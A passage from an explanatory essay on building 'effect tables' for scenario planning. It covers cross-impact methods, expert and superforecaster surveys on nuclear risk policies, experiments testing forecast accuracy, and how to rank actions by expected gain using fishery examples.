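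The two judgements are sensible as causal claims, though. More plastic could lead to demands for regulation, and regulation could then hold back plastic. They conflict only if they are conditional probabilities, because if learning that one event happened makes the other more likely, the reverse must also be true. Gordon's question about a "new probability" allows both interpretations.

Checking pairs is also not enough when there are three or more events. Suppose three events each have a probability of 50%, and experts say that no two of them can happen together. Every pair passes, because the two probabilities add up to 100%. But all three add up to 150%, and the total for events that exclude one another can't exceed 100%.

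Norman Dalkey dealt with incoherent judgements within the rules of probability. His chapter in *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) covers consistent probabilities and how to resolve inconsistencies. According to Roponen and Salo, his method calculates a possible set of scenario probabilities once the matrix of judgements is consistent. *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (Jackson and Lawton, 1976) also sets out requirements for admissible probabilities, and derives limits on how likely several events are to happen together. These limits could replace the random runs.

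In SMIC, a French method from 1974, experts estimate each event's probability both if another event happens and if it doesn't. Their estimates are then changed as little as possible to make them consistent with the rules of probability. According to Panula-Ontto, several corrected sets can satisfy these rules, so the choice among them is partly arbitrary. Michel Godet, one of SMIC's developers, acknowledges this drawback.

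Murray Turoff instead gave up the requirement. His approach, published in 1972, converts probabilities to the log-odds scale, on which 50% is zero, and adds up the influences of different events. Turoff and Bañuls compare this to quantum mechanics in *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis* and accept that the influences don't follow the usual rules of probability. Schindler's heading for the approach is "assumed consistency".

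Turoff and Bañuls apply it to software projects, with Turoff supplying all the estimates. They then describe an organisation that prefers off-the-shelf software, has no separate evaluation unit, doesn't expect its managers to understand computers and doesn't sell technology. In the first step of the calculation, the probability that users consider a new system a success drops from 40% to 0.5%. That drop seems far too large. Adding the influences counts each one in full, although lacking an evaluation unit and having managers who don't understand computers may be much the same problem.

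### Ranges and ratios

Salo and colleagues let experts make less exact statements and treat each statement as a limit on the probabilities of all the scenarios. A computer then searches for the lowest and highest levels of risk that fit these limits. They illustrate the approach with nuclear waste repositories.

In the bay example, suppose the biologist will say only that the chance of recovery is between 50% and 70% with a closure and between 10% and 30% without one. The overall probability of recovery is then between 22% and 42% without the survey, and between 30% and 50% with it. The survey raises that probability by 4 to 12 points, because it makes a closure 20 points more likely and a closure adds 20 to 60 points to the chance of recovery. Subtracting one overall range from the other would give an effect between −12 and +28 points, which wrongly suggests that the survey could do harm,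 because it combines different estimates from the biologist's ranges for the two cases.

That subtraction is a mistake because it uses the biologist's pessimistic figures in one case and her optimistic figures in the other, when the same figures should apply to both. The closure adds between 20 and 60 points to the chance of recovery, and the survey adds 20 points to the chance of a closure, so the survey's effect is between 4 and 12 points. Planners who want ranges in an effect table should calculate them for the change in probability.

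Salo and colleagues measure a cross-impact as a ratio: the probability of one event given another, divided by the first event's overall probability. In the bay, a closure raises the probability of recovery from 32% to 60%, a ratio of 1.875. The ratio is the same in the other direction, so someone who learned only that the stock had recovered should raise the probability of an earlier closure from 30% to about 56%. Because the ratio is symmetric, the experts have half as many questions to answer and can't contradict themselves as they did about plastics.

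It also means the ratios don't describe causes, since a recovery in 2035 can't cause a closure in 2030. Roponen and Salo acknowledge that their cross-impacts include correlations. If planners add an action to such a matrix and look up the probabilities given that action, they get conditional forecasts, which may differ from the action's effects.

The bounds also require the experts' statements to be consistent, which is difficult to check when there are many uncertainties. Roponen and Salo therefore accept inconsistent answers and use a computer to find scenario probabilities that fit them closely. They tried this with eight experts in a study of how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. The experts settled on 11 uncertainties with three outcomes each, which makes 177,147 scenarios. They rated cross-impacts from −3 to +3, and the analysts converted these ratings to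 ratios between 1/3 and 3.

Some of the ratings were impossible. In one row, stable growth in the printing industry made at least one of the three possible falls in printing costs more likely and none of them less likely. The same error can occur in a row of an effect table. Roponen and Salo's method still produced a probability for every scenario, in 3.9 seconds on a laptop. They found a 41% probability that printed spare parts would have little importance in either peacetime or a crisis. If the military's access to digital models of the parts remained very limited, the parts had almost no chance of becoming important, so Roponen and Salo recommended collecting models early if the military wanted to print parts. This result is a conditional forecast, but the advice seems sound because nobody can print a part without a model of it.

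### Cross-impact balances

In 2006, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced a method that doesn't use probabilities. According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, analysts choose a set of variables, list a few possible states for each, and score how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every state of the other variables. A program called ScenarioWizard then checks every combination of states and keeps those whose states support one another.

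The two-country fishery has two variables, the stock and the quota agreement. Suppose the planners choose these scores:

| If this is the case | Stock recovers | Stock declines | Agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock recovers | | | +1 | −1 |
| Stock declines | | | −2 | +2 |
| Agreement | +2 | −2 | | |
| No agreement | −1 | +1 | | |

A scenario is consistent if no variable has a state that scores higher than the one it takes in that scenario. In S1, the stock recovers and there is an agreement. The agreement favours recovery (+2 against −2) and recovery favours the agreement (+1 against −1), so S1 is consistent. S4, with a decline and no agreement, is consistent for similar reasons. S2 (recovery without an agreement) and S3 (decline with an agreement) are inconsistent, because a lack of agreement favours decline and an agreement favours recovery.

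To study an intervention, the planners can add its scores and check the scenarios again. If joint monitoring adds 3 to "agreement" and subtracts 3 from "no agreement", the scores become +1 and −1, so a declining stock no longer prevents a deal. S4 is now inconsistent and only S1 remains. But if monitoring adds and subtracts only 1, the scores are −1 and +1, and the list of consistent scenarios stays the same. Depending on one score, the method would show either that monitoring has no effect or that it eliminates the worst outcome. An effect table can record anything in between, such as the fall from 10% to 8% in the original example.

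A scenario can also be probable without being consistent. The planners gave S2 and S3 a combined baseline of 50%, and neither is on the list. Real situations can stay unbalanced for years, which matters particularly if the planners judge the scenarios at a fixed date. The list is more useful for finding combinations that would tend to last once they came about.

A program can start from every combination of states, change one variable at a time to its best-supported state, and count how many starting points lead to each scenario. The resulting shares don't belong in an effect table as probabilities, because they depend on the order of the adjustments and on how finely the planners divided the states. In the fishery, if the program always adjusts the agreement first, two of the four starting points lead to S1 and two lead to S4. If the planners then divide "stock declines" into "declines slowly"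 and "collapses", with the same scores for both, there are six starting points, and only two of them lead to S1. Its share falls from a half to a third, even though nobody has learned anything about the fishery.

Counting is more defensible in Gordon's method, because the runs start from stated probabilities. But a share of runs still reflects the program's rules as well as the experts' beliefs, as the chemical example shows. Counting is also unreliable for rare scenarios. In 1,000 runs, a scenario with a probability of 0.1% appears about once on average, and in more than a third of such sets it doesn't appear at all.

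### Whether the extra judgements are worth making

A full cross-impact matrix takes a lot of work. Ten events need 90 conditional judgements and 40 events need 1,560, and Gordon admits that people are likely to tire before they finish. Turoff needed about 196 estimates for his 18 events. Cross-impact balances can need even more because analysts score states instead of events. Ten variables with four states each require 1,440 scores.

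Intermediate events can save work if many actions operate through the same one. If the cooperative has 20 proposals and four scenarios, rating them directly takes 80 judgements. If all the proposals work only by making a closure more or less likely, raters need just 29: the baseline probability of a closure, its probability under each proposal, and the probability of each scenario with and without a closure. With three intermediate events, the same approach takes 95 judgements, including the probability of each scenario under all eight combinations of the events. Raters would also have to judge how the events affect one another.

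The main benefit is that people can see where they disagree. Two raters might both write +8 for the survey. One thinks it would raise the chance of a closure by 10 points and that a closure would raise the chance of recovery by 80. The other thinks the figures are 40 and 20. They would give the cooperative different advice, since the first should want a more persuasive survey and the second a stricter closure. Analysts can also change one judgement at a time and see how much the result changes, which shows where further research would help. The council's decision will also be known by 2030, five years before anyone can check the stock.

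A detailed model can seem more complete than it is. Gordon warns that any influence missing from the list of events has no effect on the results, and that pairwise questions miss interactions among three or more events. Panula-Ontto finds that people rarely use cross-impact methods, and suggests that this is partly because of poor software and unclear documentation. The number of questions is probably just as important a reason.

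For most effect tables, it seems better to draw short chains with one or two intermediate events, and only for the cells that could change the decision. Raters should estimate the whole effect directly before they see the chain's result. If the cooperative's chair expects the survey to add 15 points and the chain gives 8, he may have overestimated the survey's effect, or he may know of a path that the chain leaves out.

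## How well people judge such effects

In the bay example, the cooperative's chair expected the survey to add 15 points, and the chain gave 8. Nobody will find out which figure was closer, because that would require comparing 2035 with the survey to 2035 without it, and only one of the two will happen.

A rater can be right about an effect's direction, its size, or the order of several actions, but being right about one doesn't guarantee the others. If two actions add 2 and 3 percentage points to a scenario's probability, a rater who says 8 and 12 has the directions and the order right but makes both effects four times too large. A rater who says 3 and 2 is close on both sizes but would pick the wrong action.

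A single outcome can't confirm any of these judgements. Suppose the country in the fishery example starts joint monitoring and S1 (recovery with an agreement) comes about. One rater had said that monitoring would raise the probability of S1 from 40% to 44%, and another that it would lower the probability from 40% to 36%. The outcome favours the first rater, but only by a ratio of 44 to 36. A third rater, who said that monitoring would lower the probability from 50% to 44%, deserves as much credit as the first, because both gave S1 a 44% probability with monitoring and nobody sees what would have happened without it.

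Measuring the effect directly would require assigning monitoring at random to many similar fisheries. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needs about 2,400 fisheries in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 44%. Behavioural scientists can run trials of that size on people, and some have used them to test forecasters. For wars and treaties, researchers can mostly measure only how much raters agree. Agreement is weaker evidence because raters who have read the same books can make the same mistakes.

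### The 2024 nuclear risk study

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, a group that works on nuclear risk, is probably the closest real counterpart to a column of an effect table. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey answers of 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters, people who had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in earlier forecasting tournaments. The typical participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires.

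The scenario was a nuclear catastrophe before 2045, in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert gave it a probability of 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. (A sample of the US public gave a median of 10%.)

In the second questionnaire, 109 of the experts and 39 of the superforecasters considered how six policies would change that probability. The researchers told them to count only a policy's causal effect and to ignore anything its adoption would reveal about the world, such as better relations between two countries.

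The policies were:

- **Crisis network:** a secure communications network links the leaders of all nuclear-armed states.
- **Failsafe reviews:** every nuclear-armed state looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident or through a false alarm, and plans how to prevent them.
- **AI risk assessment:** the five permanent members of the UN Security Council develop a shared way to assess AI in nuclear command systems and agree not to use high-risk models there.
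- **Test ban:** all nuclear-armed states ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.
- **Fissile material treaty:** the same five states, India and Pakistan sign a treaty to stop producing material for nuclear weapons.
- **End of sole authority:** the US president can no longer authorise a nuclear launch alone.

The table gives the median reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, first relative to each participant's own forecast and then in percentage points.

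| Policy | Experts, relative | Experts, points | Superforecasters, relative | Superforecasters, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 25% | 0.85 | 15% | 0.1 |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 0.5 | 10% | 0.1 |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 0.5 | 7% | 0.04 |
| Test ban | 10% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.01 |
| End of sole authority | 10% | 0.1 | 3% | 0.02 |
| Fissile material treaty | 9% | 0.01 | 3% | 0.01 |
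| All six together | 50% | 2 | 42% | 0.3 |

The experts and superforecasters largely agree on how to rank the policies. By relative reduction, the two groups' medians never place a pair of policies in opposite orders, though each group has some ties. They disagree much more about the size of the reductions. For the crisis network, the experts' reduction is 8.5 times the superforecasters' in percentage points but only about 1.7 times in relative terms. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is, not what the network would do.

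These are medians, so they don't describe any one person's beliefs. The participant who gave the median answer in one column usually didn't give it in another. For example, a 5% risk and a 10% relative reduction would make the test ban worth 0.5 points, but the experts' median reduction in points is only 0.05. The experts' relative reductions for the six policies add up to 94%, far more than the 50% they expect from all six together, which suggests that the policies overlap a great deal. Their reductions in points add up to 2.01, almost exactly the 2 points for all six together, which suggests no overlap. For a single rater, the ratio of the summed effects to the combined effect would be the same in both measures.

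Even the ranking of actions can depend on whether their effects are measured in relative terms or in percentage points. Superforecasters' median estimates put the test ban ahead of ending sole authority in relative terms (5% against 3%) but behind it in percentage points (0.01 against 0.02). This can happen because the medians are taken across forecasters with different baseline probabilities.

Individuals also disagreed far more than the medians suggest. The middle half of the experts expected the crisis network to reduce the risk by between 10% and 51%, or 0.02 to 4.4 percentage points. In a separate exercise, participants ranked nine policies (the six above and three for one region) by how much they wanted them to happen. The crisis network was in the top three for 58% of experts and 62% of superforecasters, so about two in five in each group left it out.

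Participants agreed most on the direction of the policies' effects. No one thought the crisis network would increase the risk, and 89% of experts and 95% of superforecasters thought it would reduce it. Participants were more divided on ending sole authority, which 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters expected to increase the risk. Those who expected an increase argued that it would slow the American response in a crisis and make nuclear deterrence less credible. A few experts thought adopting all six policies would be destabilising.

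In *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* (2019), Scouras warns that we often don't know whether a proposed measure, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, would have a positive or negative net effect. The survey can't refute this, because it recorded people's beliefs rather than the policies' effects, and both groups read the same descriptions of the policies.

In October 2025, Harvard Kennedy School hosted a seminar on *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a later article from the survey. The abstract that the school's Belfer Center published for the event repeats the medians of 5% and 1%. It still describes crisis communication as the most promising policy and ending sole authority as relatively less important.

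### An early test of the forecasters

Williams and colleagues could not wait until 2045 to learn who was right, so they asked every participant to predict the median expert's answers about the risk of catastrophe and about five events that might happen by 2030. They cite earlier work in which forecasts rewarded for this kind of prediction were as accurate as forecasts rewarded for being correct.

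The results don't show whom to trust. Superforecasters were better at predicting the experts' median for a catastrophe, while experts were better at predicting their colleagues' medians for the events. Among the experts, the third who did worst on the catastrophe question gave a median risk of 25%, compared with 2% for the best third. But experts who did well on the events tended to give higher risks than those who did badly. A planner who chose experts by their performance on the catastrophe question would therefore get a lower risk estimate than one who chose them by their performance on the events.

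Experts with more years in the field expected the policies to achieve less. They may have watched many promising agreements fail, or they may have become too cynical. It's impossible to tell which from their answers alone.

### The Carnegie pilot

The nuclear study covered the whole world over two decades. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked a narrower question about how a particular crisis would escalate. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) describes three one-day workshops on US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. Each had 12 to 14 participants, including forecasters, nuclear experts and country specialists.

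Every workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 that began with 25 deaths. A crisis could then cross five further thresholds:

1. 100 additional deaths
2. the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
3. the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
4. the United States uses one
5. the adversary uses one against a US state

Participants estimated the probability of moving from each threshold to the next. They could also add shortcuts, such as going from the first deaths straight to a nuclear alert.

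For one of the China crises, the implied probabilities of a nuclear strike on a US state spanned 20 orders of magnitude. This is partly because multiplying the probabilities of the steps compounds the differences between people's estimates. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 for the whole ladder, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. Kwong and colleagues add that some of the tiniest estimates probably mean the same thing, that the person considers such a strike practically impossible.

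Despite this, participants in the different workshops gave fairly similar answers about which step mattered most. The researchers calculated how much the probability of a strike on a US state would fall if one step became 1% less likely in relative terms. The largest reductions generally came from the three highest steps: nuclear alert to regional use, regional use to American use, and American use to a strike on a US state. An early nuclear alert also mattered, since participants thought there was about a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died when an alert began.

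The workshops seem to show the same pattern as the nuclear study, with more agreement on the order of effects than on their size, but their method could have produced some of it. If escalation can only go up one step at a time, making any step 1% less likely reduces the final probability by 1%, so all the steps matter equally. Early steps matter less only when shortcuts bypass them. Participants had to estimate the steps in sequence but could leave out the shortcuts, and Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured step-by-step escalation.

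The ranking also applies to steps, not to actions. The researchers told participants which step mattered most according to the participants' own figures and asked for a practical way to make it less likely. Many struggled, especially with the highest steps. Participants mostly recommended the policies they would have recommended before the workshop. Each row of an effect table needs both an important step and an action that changes it, and finding the action seems to have been harder.

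Kwong and colleagues still think forecasting is useful, mainly because it reveals how much experts disagree and where. But they say that using it to compare actions in a crisis "will not yield reliable estimates of how the likelihood of escalation will change". That judgement comes from a pilot with 36 participants, but it concerns exactly the kind of estimate that each cell should contain.

### Forecasts that experiments could check

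Raters get clear feedback when they predict the results of a randomised experiment. DellaVigna and Pope ran one on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and describe it in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017). Nearly 10,000 people pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The researchers randomly assigned them to 18 treatments, with about 550 people in each. Some treatments paid a bonus per 100 points, while others relied on motives such as comparison with other workers.

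DellaVigna and Pope gave 208 academic experts the results of three treatments and asked them to predict the average score in the other 15. The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores. A correlation of 1 means that the forecasts and results lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Correlation doesn't measure errors in size, since forecasts that doubled every effect could still have a correlation of 1, so DellaVigna and Pope also measured the average distance between forecasts and results.

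By that measure, the average forecast was better than those of 96% of the individual experts. Averaging the forecasts of just five experts was much better than relying on one. Experts with higher academic rank, more citations or previous work on the topic did not forecast more accurately, although the experts had expected the most cited among them to do better.

Students and workers from the website predicted the scores less accurately than the experts did, but they ranked the treatments equally well. These non-experts tended to misjudge the general level of effort, and an error that shifts every forecast by the same amount doesn't change their order. In every group, a typical individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true order. Averaging the forecasts raised the correlation to 0.83 for the experts and 0.95 for the website workers. The version of the study that DellaVigna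 and Pope published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018 has the same main findings.

This supports asking raters to rank effects as well as estimate their sizes. But a second experiment shows that raters can also get the ranking wrong. In a megastudy, a field experiment that tests many interventions at once, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024) tested eight sets of text messages on 3.66 million CVS Pharmacy customers in the United States (*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*). All the messages encouraged people to get a COVID-19 booster, and one set also offered a free return trip to the pharmacy.

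Behavioural scientists and members of the public both predicted that the free ride would work better than the other messages, but it didn't. Compared with no message, the basic reminder raised vaccination within 30 days by 1.00 percentage point, and the reminder with a free ride raised it by 0.97. The best message, which suggested a time and place for an appointment, raised it by 1.20 points, and the worst raised it by 0.95.

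The forecasters' mistake was reasonable, because people who live farther from a vaccination site are less likely to get vaccinated, which suggests that removing the cost of travel would help. But people who live farther away may also differ in other ways, and everyone in the trial had already managed to get vaccinated. Milkman and colleagues also point out that cash rewards had not measurably increased COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, even though people could have spent the cash on transport. The US government ran a similar free-ride scheme in 2021, but nobody evaluated it.

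Averaging couldn't have prevented this error, because the forecasters shared it. If raters make independent errors of typically 10 points, the average of 5 raters is typically off by about 4.5 points (10/√5), and the average of 25 by about 2. If every rater also overestimates an effect by 5 points, averaging doesn't reduce that shared error, however many raters there are.

Getting the order wrong would have meant few lost vaccinations, because the best message and the free ride differed by only 0.24 percentage points, or about one vaccination for every 420 people. The bigger loss would have been the money spent on rides. Even a good rater will often misorder actions whose effects are nearly equal.

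Raters can also misjudge the baseline. In *Policy makers believe money motivates more than it does*, a study of vaccination incentives, policy makers did not accurately predict how many people in the control group would respond. Most also expected the incentive to produce a large increase, both in percentage points and relative to their own baseline guess. The study suggests looking at rankings or relative changes when people misjudge the baseline, but the predicted relative changes were also too optimistic.

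Past trials can help raters choose a realistic size. In the CVS trial, the reminders together raised the vaccination rate by 21%, which was only 1.05 percentage points because the rate without them was about 5%. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* lists further examples, including a text message that raised vaccination rates by 5% when patients received it twice before a doctor's appointment. It also cites a trial of 53 ways to encourage members of a fitness chain to exercise, in which the most successful raised weekly visits by up to 27%. That figure needs some caution, because the best of 53 results is usually partly due to luck. The review *Megastudies* explains that such trials let researchers compare interventions that would otherwise be tested on different samples, with different methods and at different times.

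### From short trials to rare scenarios

The results of these experiments are easier to predict than a treaty's effect on the probability of a war. DellaVigna and Pope's experts started with three known results from the same task. Participants in the nuclear study had no comparable figures, because nobody has measured how much any policy changed the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The experiments also finished within minutes or weeks, whereas other governments have decades to respond to a treaty, evade it or withdraw from it.

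DellaVigna and Pope are cautious about applying their results elsewhere. They note that the key-pressing task was artificial and that their experts spent only a few minutes on the forecasts. Experts might do better where knowledge of institutions matters, or where they have time to study the question. The nuclear experts had both advantages, but no one can say how much these helped them.

Most evidence that some forecasters reliably beat chance comes from questions that resolve within one to six months, according to Williams and colleagues. A rare exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023), which returns to questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997. Some concerned changes in national borders and in which countries have nuclear weapons, and the last of these became possible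 to score in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance", because such things change slowly and have known causes. Other questions from that time are still open, including whether anyone will use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave this a median probability of 29%.

Even a perfect record on such questions would show only that someone can estimate how likely an event is. An effect is the difference between two such estimates, so small errors in them can be large relative to the effect. Suppose the true probabilities are 10% without an action and 8% with it. A forecaster who says 11% and 7% is off by only 1 percentage point each time, which is excellent for a forecast over 20 years, but the estimated effect is 4 points, twice the true one. If both estimates are too high by the same amount, the error cancels out, so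 a rater who is bad at forecasting wars could still be good at comparing policies.

The experiments are more directly useful for the first step of a chain. A trial can test whether a reminder gets people to go to a pharmacy, and a similar one might test whether catch records change what fishing crews report, but not whether better reports lead to a treaty. For the later steps, the experiments mainly offer general lessons, such as that average judgments are more accurate than most individual ones and that a plausible story can mislead almost everyone.

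### Common errors in conditional judgements

Some people have trouble understanding the question. At the Carnegie workshops, some participants did not know what a conditional probability was, and some still had difficulty after an explanation and practice. Many of them were experienced specialists, the people a planner would want as raters.

People can also be more certain about how something will happen than they realise. The Carnegie participants said repeatedly that nobody could predict how a crisis would escalate. Yet their figures implied that, if a crisis ended in a strike on a US state, there was a 70% to 75% chance that it had followed one particular path out of 16 possible ones. They also disagreed about which path was most likely, favouring between five and eight different ones in each crisis. An effect table based on one participant's favourite path would underrate any action that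 works on the others.

Another error is to use the overall forecast as the baseline. In the first questionnaire of the nuclear study, the median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and said that an invasion would make a nuclear catastrophe 2.3 times as likely as in their overall forecast. Suppose that one person holds these views and gives the catastrophe an overall probability of 5%. The probability given an invasion is then 2.3 × 5% = 11.5%. Without an invasion, it is lower:

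(5% − 0.25 × 11.5%) / 0.75 ≈ 2.8%

A catastrophe is therefore about four times as likely with an invasion as without one, not 2.3 times. Someone who copied 2.3 into a table as the comparison between invasion and no invasion would make the difference much too small. (Either ratio is still a conditional forecast, with all the problems of the 2023 AI workshop's figures.)

### What improves the judgements

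Averaging has the best evidence behind it, but planners have to decide how to average. If one rater puts a probability at 10% and another at 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%, and the second estimate barely affects it. The geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 1%. When estimates differ by orders of magnitude, as they did at Carnegie, this choice can matter more than who takes part. Kwong and colleagues mostly used medians for this reason. It would be sensible for an effect table to include the individual estimates next to the average, or at least the range of the middle half.

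Averages also work best if the raters' errors are independent. At the Carnegie workshops, participants discussed how a crisis might escalate but did not share their probabilities, so that nobody would drift towards a colleague's number. Kwong and colleagues suggest testing open debate about the numbers, but warn that social pressure might then push people to agree, making the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

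Choosing raters by reputation seems to do little to improve predictions. DellaVigna and Pope had more success with a short test, because people who predicted the effect of one simple treatment well tended to do well on the rest, particularly if they were not experts. Using this and other measures, such as people's confidence, the researchers picked out the top fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who then predicted new results about 15% better than the experts. Planners could similarly test raters on a few past actions whose effects researchers have measured, such as trials of catch reporting in other fisheries.

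Separating the steps helps raters find the source of a disagreement, but each added step can add error, which is another reason to keep chains short. Suppose a rater is typically wrong by a factor of 3 at every step. If the errors are independent, the result of a five-step chain is typically wrong by a factor of about 12 (3 to the power √5). If the rater is too pessimistic by a factor of 3 at every step, the result is wrong by a factor of 243.

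Breaking a scenario into steps is more valuable when events soon show whether the estimates were reasonable. Open Nuclear Network's *Can We Predict the Next Crisis?* describes a forecasting group, Swift, that breaks conflicts into the events that come before them. In crises between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran, Swift produced forecasts quickly enough to inform responses within 12 hours. Forecasters learn within days whether such events happen, so they can build a track record, which they couldn't do by forecasting nuclear war itself.

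A computer can catch incoherent answers while the raters are still present. Participants in the nuclear study gave the same four kinds of number as in the bay example, so a program could have checked the numbers for coherence and prompted them to choose which one to change. This is better than adjusting the numbers afterwards, because only the participant knows which figure was a guess. Coherent answers can still be wrong. For example, an expert who believed that free rides would double the vaccination rate could have given a coherent set of probabilities.

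Written reasons don't reliably bring people's views closer together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither side changed the other's views much.

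Reasons are still worth recording because they explain what a number means. Participants in the nuclear study disagreed about whether an accidental nuclear explosion would raise or lower the risk of a later catastrophe. Those who expected it to lower the risk thought it would be a warning that led governments to act. Some who doubted the crisis network said that governments had ignored earlier hotlines, and others said that the network wouldn't remove the causes of conflict. A planner could address the first doubt, but not the second, by adding regular drills to the proposal.

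## How to read a ranking of single actions

Even if every figure in the fishery table were correct, the planners would have to choose a criterion before ranking the three actions, because each ranks first by a different reasonable criterion. The trade threat (C) most raises the probability of the best scenario, S1, while cutting the country's own catch (B) most lowers the probability of the worst, S4. Joint monitoring (A) has the largest expected gain if the planners value the four scenarios at 100, 60, 20 and 0.

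| | Change in S1 | Change in S4 | Expected gain if S2 is worth 60 | Expected gain if S2 is worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: joint monitoring | +4 | −2 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| B: cut own catch alone | −6 | −4 | +0.8 | +4.4 |
| C: trade threat | +6 | +2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |

In the last column, the catch cut moves from last place to first, and the trade threat becomes worse than doing nothing. The effects on probability are the same in both columns, and only the value of S2 (recovery without an agreement) has changed.

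Performance tables have the same problem. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, applied a range of criteria to three water-management problems and counted how often two criteria put a pair of options in the same order. In a study of Adelaide's water supply, with 72 options and 125 scenarios, the best-case and worst-case criteria agreed on only 49% of pairs. For flood damage on an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine delta, they agreed on 95%. Criteria tend to agree when one option does better than another in most scenarios, which planners can only find out by checking.

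Some of these criteria don't work for an effect table. Judging each action by its worst possible outcome produces a tie between all three fishery actions, because S4 remains possible under each. Judging by the best possible outcome also produces a tie. A useful criterion for an effect table has to account for how likely the outcomes are.

### Expected gain

To calculate an expected gain, the planners need a value for each scenario. They can set the best scenario, S1, at 100 and the worst, S4, at 0, then ask the decision maker to compare S2 with a gamble between S1 and S4. If S2 for certain seems exactly as good as a 60% chance of S1 and a 40% chance of S4, S2 has a value of 60. Vilkkumaa and colleagues describe such hypothetical gambles as a standard way to find out how much someone values different outcomes.

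Let v₁ to vₙ be the values and, as before, p₁ to pₙ the baseline probabilities and q₁ to qₙ the probabilities with the action. Subtracting the expected value without the action from the expected value with it gives:

Expected gain = (q₁ − p₁)v₁ + … + (qₙ − pₙ)vₙ

For joint monitoring, the gain is 0.04 × 100 + 0 × 60 − 0.02 × 20 − 0.02 × 0 = 3.6. This is as good as moving 3.6 percentage points of probability from the worst scenario to the best.

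Adding the same constant k to every value doesn't change an action's expected gain, because it adds k × [(q₁ − p₁) + … + (qₙ − pₙ)], and these changes in probability sum to zero. Multiplying every value by the same positive number multiplies all the gains by that number, so their order stays the same. The planners can therefore choose any numbers for the bottom and top of the scale.

The freedom to choose where the scale starts depends on each row summing to zero. If someone enters joint monitoring as +4 under S1 and forgets the two falls, its gain is 4 on the original scale but 8 on a scale from 100 to 200, so its place in the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

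The values of the middle scenarios reflect what the country cares about, and in the fishery the ranking depends on one of them, S2. If S1, S3 and S4 stay at 100, 20 and 0, the trade threat comes first when S2 is worth less than 30, joint monitoring when it is worth between 30 and about 83, and the catch cut when it is worth more than that. A value of 90 for S2 means the country cares mostly about the fish and would give up little to get a treaty. Two ministers who disagree about the ranking may therefore agree on every effect and disagree only about how much a treaty matters.

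Planners often rank scenarios and then attach numbers to the ranking without much thought. *Welfare and Inequality Comparisons for Uni- and Multi-dimensional Distributions of Ordinal Data* (2017) describes the danger of doing this for variables such as self-reported health, whose categories have an order but no numerical values. Conclusions from standard tools can reverse when someone picks different numbers for the same categories.

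### When planners agree only on the order

If the planners agree on the order of the scenarios from best to worst, they can sometimes judge an action without assigning a value to each scenario. They keep a running total of the probability changes in the action's row, from the best scenario to the worst. If the total is never negative and is positive at least once, the action is better than doing nothing for any values that follow that order.

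| | S1 | S1 and S2 | S1, S2 and S3 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: joint monitoring | +4 | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| B: cut own catch alone | −6 | +6 | +4 | 0 |
| C: trade threat | +6 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Joint monitoring passes the test. The catch cut fails at the first total because it makes the best scenario less likely. The trade threat fails at the second because it lowers the combined probability of the two scenarios in which the stock recovers.

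The test works because a scenario's value is a sum of steps. Going from S4 to S1 means climbing from S4 to S3, from S3 to S2 and from S2 to S1. Each running total is the change in the probability of getting at least that far up. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the first three totals (as fractions), the expected gain is:

T₁(v₁ − v₂) + T₂(v₂ − v₃) + T₃(v₃ − v₄)

With the original values, monitoring gains 0.04 × 40 + 0.04 × 40 + 0.02 × 20 = 3.6, as before. If the values follow the agreed order, no step can be negative, so the gain can be negative only if one of the totals is.

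An action that fails is bad under at least one set of values in the agreed order, but not necessarily under all of them. The trade threat, for example, gives a loss of 1.92 with values of 100, 99, 1 and 0, and the catch cut gives a loss of 5.78 with values of 100, 2, 1 and 0.

The totals also limit the expected gain, which is a weighted average of the first three totals because the steps always add up to 100. Joint monitoring must gain between 2 and 4, whatever the values. The catch cut could range from a loss of 6 to a gain of 6, and the trade threat from a loss of 2 to a gain of 6. A planner who doesn't know what the minister wants therefore has a good reason to recommend monitoring, though either of the other two could turn out to be better.

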